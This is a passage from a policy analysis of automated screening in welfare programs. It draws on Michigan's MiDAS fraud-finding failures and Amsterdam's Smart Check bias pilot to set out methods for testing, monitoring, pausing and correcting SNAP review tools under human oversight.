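The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that MiDAS had identified but staff had later worked on, including by contacting the claimant (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer*, 2017). By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages.

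These cases are the closest to today's flagging tools, because the software flagged them and a person then took part. Nearly half the findings were still wrong. The reversal rate was much lower than for the fully automatic cases, perhaps because staff caught some mistakes, but the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

When the agency finished reviewing the cases in August 2017, it had reversed about 44,000 of more than 62,000, or 70%, and was refunding $20.8 million, according to the Associated Press's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Michigan Building Trades gives a reversal rate of 85%, but the Associated Press's case counts support the lower figure. None of the people in these cases had appealed their fraud penalties, so the lack of appeals was not a sign that the penalties were correct.

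### The settlements

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and only trained staff have made them since. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced that the agency had written its reforms into a settlement with people who had sued in federal court.

A separate class action alleged that the state had seized people's property without due process. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could receive damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million, according to Michigan Public (2022). A court gave final approval in January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), so the average payment was at most about $6,700.

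Many others the state had wrongly accused could not claim from the settlement, because eligibility depended on when the state first took their money. According to Michigan Public, more than 1,000 of the accused had declared bankruptcy because they couldn't pay the amounts MiDAS calculated they owed.

### How far the comparison goes

MiDAS issued findings and fines, while Michigan's current SNAP tool flags possible errors for a specialist to check. Its flags also usually concern the size of a benefit, not fraud.

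MiDAS, which was not a generative model, repeated the same mistake because of its averaging rule, so once the agency understood the rule it could look for the affected cases. A generative model may misread one lease and read the next correctly, which makes its mistakes harder to trace. But if a flag points to a page in the file, the household has something to contest. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Michigan Advance that nobody could explain MiDAS's findings, so human review on appeal was meaningless.

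The comparison is stronger on procedure and money. MiDAS turned a data mismatch into a letter with a short deadline, and a SNAP tool can do the same if its flags automatically prompt document requests. Michigan also gained financially from its fraud findings. The unemployment agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, says people have linked that increase to MiDAS. A state with a high SNAP error rate would gain by avoiding costs rather than collecting fines, but wrongful refusals could save it money too.

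MiDAS is evidence that wrong decisions can accumulate for nearly two years when an agency doesn't check them and the people affected don't appeal, but it is a poor guide to how accurate a generative tool will be.

### Errors that staff make without a tool

Staff made many mistakes before AI screening arrived. States wrongly refused, suspended or ended benefits in about one in six of the cases that reviewers sampled in 2023. USDA also found that 17% of states' requests for verification that year were unnecessary or badly handled.

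Underpayments came to 1.64% of SNAP benefits in 2023, or about $1.5 billion. Michigan alone underpaid households by about $59 million, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. A good tool could get some of this money to people sooner. If a household reports $300 a month in child care costs and the caseworker forgets to deduct them, the household may lose about $90 a month, or $540 over a six-month approval, because benefits fall by 30 cents for each dollar of net income. A flag before payment could prevent that loss. Correctly flagging an overpayment can also help a household by sparing it a debt.

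Decisions also depend on who handles the case. Magesh and colleagues describe unemployment insurance and similar programs as "benefits roulette" because the adjudicator assigned may affect the outcome more than the facts do. They cite an estimated error rate of 20–40% in the US Labor Department's workers' compensation system. In their own Colorado trial, the quality of work also varied between adjudicators when they worked without the tool, and the tool may have reduced those differences.

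A shared tool could make decisions more consistent, but it could also spread a single mistake across a whole state. If the tool applies the child care deduction incorrectly, the error affects every household that claims the deduction, rather than only the households in one caseworker's caseload.

A shift toward the tool may benefit applicants overall if the tool is more accurate than the staff it influences. To find out, an agency would have to compare the tool's results with those of its own staff working under their usual time pressure. The comparison would have to include refusals and delays as well as payments, because a tool could improve benefit amounts while making it harder to get any benefit.

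### What studies have measured

None of the studies of generative tools discussed so far measured whether screening shifted decisions from officials to the tool. Seattle's trial of CivCheck could not show whether applicants give up after a failed pre-check, because no applicants used the tool. The experiments with Los Angeles caseworkers and with law students showed how people respond to suggestions, but no real applicant was waiting for a result. MiDAS did take over decisions, but openly and without a generative model.

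The Colorado trial came closest, because it tested whether a generative tool would lead adjudicators to send more requests for information. Magesh and colleagues worried that the tool might make it "too easy" to send questions a claimant didn't need to answer. Adjudicators followed up on 87% of claims both with and without the tool, but when they followed up, they asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it.

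That is an increase of about 13% in the number of questions. The trial can't show whether the extra questions would have mattered, because the claims were old and no claimant had to answer them or lost benefits by failing to. The tool also drafted questions instead of flagging errors, and a flag for a missing document may push staff harder toward sending a request than a drafted question would. Magesh and colleagues recommend that future studies measure the number of rounds of questions, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals.

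## Testing the tool and its reviewers together

An agency can test a screening tool on old files without risk to applicants, but such a test leaves out the reviewers who will act on the tool's flags. Tests with reviewers and live applications are more informative, but a mistake in one can cause a family to lose its food benefits. It makes sense to begin with old files and let the tool affect real cases only after it has passed the safer tests.

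### Old cases with known answers

The agency first runs the tool on closed cases for which it knows the right result, and counts correct flags, false flags and missed errors. Chohlas-Wood notes that this would require a large number of case documents, the state's written policy and independent assessments of which cases contain errors. The agency can't treat the original caseworker's decision as the right result, because that decision may contain the mistakes the tool should find.

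SNAP quality control reviews are a better source of correct answers, but the agency should separately count errors that could not be detected from the file. It should also withhold some cases from the vendor, which could otherwise adjust the tool until it passed the test.

Old files can't show what reviewers will do with the flags, or how well the tool works on this month's documents and rules.

### Silent running

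Next, the tool checks new applications as they arrive, while staff work as usual and cannot see its flags. The agency learns how the tool handles blurry photos and recent policy changes without letting it affect any decisions.

When the tool and the caseworker disagree, a third person has to establish which is right. That person should also check a random sample of cases in which they agree, because both may have missed the same error. Each check needs a recorded answer, because Seattle's trial showed that an agency learns little when it counts silence as agreement.

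If the tool flags a $200 underpayment during silent running and nobody checks the flag, the benefit agency has ignored a warning that a family is getting less than it is owed. A separate team could check the most serious flags soon after each decision and correct any real errors.

### Blind double review

Two reviewers examine the same case, one with the tool's flags and one without, and neither sees the other's conclusion. Someone who doesn't know which reviewer had the flags settles any disagreement. Comparing the reviewers' results shows whether flags help them find errors, and whether reviewers with flags stop looking for errors the tool didn't flag.

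Raw agreement between two reviewers can be misleading. If each finds an error in 10% of cases, they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Agreement of 90% is only 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026), which describes quality checks on test questions written by AI, uses this kind of chance-corrected measure. If two experienced reviewers often disagree about a rule, the agency should clarify the rule before it blames the tool.

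Double review is expensive, and reviewers may take more care because they know a colleague is checking the same file.

### Planted errors and planted false flags

An agency can also plant errors itself, so it knows where they are. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted errors in ten published psychology papers to test whether AI systems could find them. Making good errors required deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, the deleted sentence explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. In a benefit case, the agency could similarly remove a pay stub or change the recorded rent.

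The paper acknowledges that this method doesn't measure false flags. The agency should also plant flags on correct entries and see whether reviewers dismiss them.

Airports have used a similar method for years. Software projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags, tells screeners immediately when they have spotted a fake, and records each screener's results. A screener whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. People miss more threats when threats are rare, partly because they become less inclined to report one, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. A reviewer whose tool is right 98% of the time may likewise become less inclined to dismiss its flags.

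Planting false flags makes them more common, so reviewers may do better during the test than they would without it. Planting a few cases at a time over a long period would be more realistic than planting many in one week. The agency should use copies of closed cases, so that no household's benefit changes and no letter goes out. It should tell staff that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are.

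### Random assignment

To find out whether the tool improves real decisions, the agency needs to compare similar cases handled with and without it. U.S. Digital Response suggests, for example, using the old review process for even-numbered cases and the new one for odd-numbered cases. It says even one or two weeks might be enough to show whether a change works well enough to extend to all cases.

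A two-week test may be long enough to compare how many errors reviewers find per hour. It is too short to see whether households answer document requests or win appeals, and usually too short to measure the errors that remain. If the old process leaves errors in 10% of cases and the new one in 8%, the agency would need to thoroughly review about 3,200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

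Reviewers who handle both groups may also apply what they learn from the flags to cases without them. Assigning whole offices to one group or the other avoids this, but with only six offices, the loss of one office's best supervisor could distort the result. If random assignment isn't possible, U.S. Digital Response recommends introducing the change in some offices earlier than in others and comparing them in the meantime.

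Studies in normal working conditions are still uncommon. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical research on overseeing AI relies mostly on controlled studies of artificial tasks. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, found comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems in employment and welfare services.

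### Sampling cases without flags

After launch, the agency should keep checking a random sample of cases that the tool did not flag. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 applications and flags 1,000. Independent reviewers check the flags and find that 700 are right, each pointing to one error.

The agency now knows that 70% of the flags are correct, but not what share of all errors the tool caught. The tool caught every error if the other 9,000 applications contain none, but only a third if they contain 1,400. The agency cannot find out which is true by checking the 1,000 flagged cases further, because they are consistent with both possibilities.

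Reviewers examine 300 unflagged cases chosen at random and find 9 errors, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the tool missed about 270 errors across all 9,000 unflagged cases. The tool caught 700 of an estimated 970 errors, or 72%.

Nine errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the table shows a 95% confidence interval.

| | If the tool missed few errors | Best estimate | If the tool missed many errors |
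|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in unflagged cases | 1.4% | 3% | 5.6% |
| Missed errors | 124 | 270 | 506 |
| Share of all errors caught | 85% | 72% | 58% |

A sample four times as large, with 36 errors in 1,200 cases, would narrow the range to about 65–79%.

The result also depends on how thorough the reviewers are. If they only read the file, they will miss the undisclosed jobs that the tool missed. If full reviews with interviews found 18 errors in the 300 cases instead of 9, the best estimate would fall to 56%.

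The tool flags 72% of the 970 errors, but reviewers may not correct every error it flags. If they correct 80% of them, as Chohlas-Wood assumed, they fix about 560, or 58% of the total.

Results for smaller groups are far less certain. If 30 of the 300 sampled households applied in Spanish and one of those cases had an error, the true error rate for Spanish-speaking applicants could be from about 0.1% to 17%. The agency should sample more heavily from such groups and adjust for this when it calculates the overall rate.

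### What a low override rate means

When reviewers dismiss only 5% of flags, the tool may be very accurate, or the reviewers may not be checking the flags. In the example, 300 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, so reviewers who dismissed 50 must have accepted at least 250 wrong ones. If only 50 flags had been wrong, the reviewers could have dismissed exactly those 50 and made no mistakes.

An agency can plant false flags to find out whether reviewers rarely override the tool because it is accurate or because they aren't checking its flags carefully. If reviewers dismiss 45 out of 50 false flags, they are probably paying attention and the tool is probably good. If they accept 40 out of 50, the low override rate is weak evidence that the tool is good. The agency must plant correct flags too, because a reviewer who dismissed everything would get a perfect score on the false ones.

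*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends analyzing such results with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people tell real signals from false ones and how much evidence they want before acting. If *H* is the share of correct flags a reviewer accepts and *F* the share of false flags, the two measures are:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- evidence threshold: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

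Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means better judgement, and a higher *c* means the reviewer demands more evidence before accepting a flag.

| Invented reviewer | Correct flags accepted | False flags accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Ben | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Carl | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.6 |

When half the flags are correct and half are false, Ana and Ben are both right 80% of the time. But Ana changes more correct benefits, while Ben leaves more errors in place. If the agency looked only at accuracy, it might give them the same training when they need opposite advice. Carl accepts nearly every flag, whether it is correct or false.

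AQuAP's developers suggest extra training for reviewers who pass every item. A benefits office should look at Carl's workload first, because training won't help much if he has two minutes for each case.

### Outcomes to track together

The payment error rate can't guide a pilot because it comes from a small sample and usually lags by two or three months, according to U.S. Digital Response. Managers need to track other outcomes alongside it because it is the only SNAP performance measure with financial penalties, according to *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

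| Outcome | What to measure | How a good result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments and underpayments | Dollars of each, from full reviews of randomly chosen cases | The combined total falls while underpayments rise |
| Wrongful denials | Full reviews of refused cases, including procedural refusals | The payment error rate leaves them out |
| Processing time | Days from filing to decision, and missed deadlines | The average falls while flagged cases wait longer |
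| Document requests | Requests per case, and how many were unnecessary | Errors fall because households that didn't reply lost their benefits |
| Withdrawals | Applications dropped after a flag, with calls to a sample of applicants | The backlog shrinks because people gave up |
| Appeals | Appeals filed and how many succeed | Few people appeal because the notice was unclear |

The agency needs these results broken down by language, disability and household type. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* found that, among people who had made no mistakes, a Swedish benefits model flagged women and people with a foreign background more often than others.

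SNAP households with the largest benefits also need attention. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates Initial Observations from Modeling Public QC Data* (2026) found that households at or near the maximum benefit tend to have more errors that count toward the official error rate, while those with small benefits tend to have errors too small to count. If a state looks only for errors that count, it will probably check more of the households with the least income, and wrongly flag more of them.

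### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went through many of these steps with Smart Check, a statistical model that selected welfare applications for human investigation. City investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

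Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement employee, who checked whether it needed investigation. A second employee then investigated and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The city also planned training and written instructions to prevent automation bias.

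The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analyzed the model and its results, gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
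| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. A model generally can't equalize all of these measures at once when one group has more real errors than another. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

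To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not. In tests on the earlier applications, this removed most of the nationality gap. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, which the city had not checked for. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) warns that overall accuracy and measures of equal treatment can hide such harms, and advises comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

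### The live pilot

Sometime between spring and August 2023 (sources differ on the dates), the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model in a pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation found something hardly changed. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

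The city's account is more favorable. According to its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

It may be fair to call the bias results "inconclusive", since 1,600 applications is a small number for comparing groups. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the gap would be about 18 people and could easily be due to chance. The other disagreement is harder to resolve because accounts differ on whether the pilot had a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications at the same time, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two.

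The Algorithm Register describes an employee checking the model's label, which would fit both accounts. But an employee who has seen the label doesn't give the city an independent result. Caseworkers could have screened a random share of the applications without the model, which would have let the city estimate how many investigations the old process would have started that summer.

Lighthouse Reports suggests the score threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias reversed.

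In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. Some of the project team wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

With this decision, Amsterdam returned to a manual process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Stopping was still reasonable, since the model had not clearly improved on that process. But the city could have used what it learned to correct the manual process. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

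Smart Check shows that a correction can work on old cases and fail on new ones, and that a pilot needs a comparison group for as long as it runs. Its particular bias doesn't carry over to generative models. Smart Check scored people by their resemblance to past cases, and reweighting past investigations won't readily fix a generative tool that wasn't trained on them. If such a tool reads some languages or kinds of document badly, the agency needs to improve how it reads them or stop using it on those files.

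### When to pause a tool

Before launching a tool, an agency should decide what would make it pause the tool, while nobody has a reason to defend disappointing results. It should stop a check at once if it discovers that the check applies an outdated income limit or has led staff to refuse eligible people, for example. If performance declines gradually, the agency needs a numerical rule for when to pause.

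Suppose the agency samples 300 unflagged cases each month and normally finds errors in 3% of them, or about 9. It could pause and investigate whenever it finds 15 or more. If the true error rate stayed at 3%, the agency would still find that many by chance about once every two years. If the rate doubled to 6%, the agency would have about an 80% chance of detecting the change in the first month. A threshold of 12 would detect problems sooner but cause many more false alarms.

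The agency must also name someone who can pause the tool. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, the clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected uses, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the problem to the vendor. Applying the framework to hiring revealed a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. A benefits agency could let one manager suspend the tool's rent check while its wage check continued.

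During a pause, staff need enough time and skill to do the checks themselves. The agency should also withdraw unanswered document requests that came from the faulty check, or a household could lose its benefits over a flag the agency no longer trusts.

### Correcting past cases and retesting

Once the agency understands a fault, it has to find everyone the fault could have affected. If the tool used last year's income limit for three weeks, that group includes households the tool did not flag, households that staff refused, and people who dropped their applications. If the agency waited for appeals, it would miss most of them, as Michigan's unemployment cases showed. For each case, the agency needs a record of the tool and policy versions used, what the tool flagged, and what the reviewer did.

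The agency should put households that wrongly lost their benefits first, followed by those that received too little. If the tool uses a fixed rule, the agency can rerun the old cases and see which results change. A generative model may give a different answer the second time, so staff should also recheck a random sample by hand to estimate how many cases the mistake affected.

The agency should test again whenever the model, its instructions or the policy changes. It should update the answers to its known cases where the rules have changed, run the new version on them, and then run it silently for a while. It should compare versions case by case, because a new version can miss fewer errors overall and still miss some that the old one caught. If the old version missed 50 of 200 known errors and the new one misses 40, those 40 might include 15 that the old version caught, perhaps mostly in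 self-employed households. The vendor's contract should require notice of every change and let the agency keep the old version until it has finished testing.

### Telling applicants what the tool flagged

When a flag affects an applicant, the agency should explain the specific discrepancy and how to respond. For example:

> You wrote that your rent is $950 a month, but the lease you sent shows $590. A software tool flagged the difference, and a caseworker has confirmed it. If your rent has gone up, please send a recent receipt or call us by October 20. We will help you if you cannot get a receipt.

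The letter should include the caseworker's phone number and be in a language the applicant reads. If the agency then reduces or refuses the benefit, its notice should state the facts and the rule behind the decision and explain how to appeal.

Someone other than the reviewer who accepted the original flag should handle the dispute, with access to the full file. The agency should record the result under the check that raised the flag. If applicants keep proving that their leases are out of date, the tool should stop treating an old lease as evidence of the current rent.
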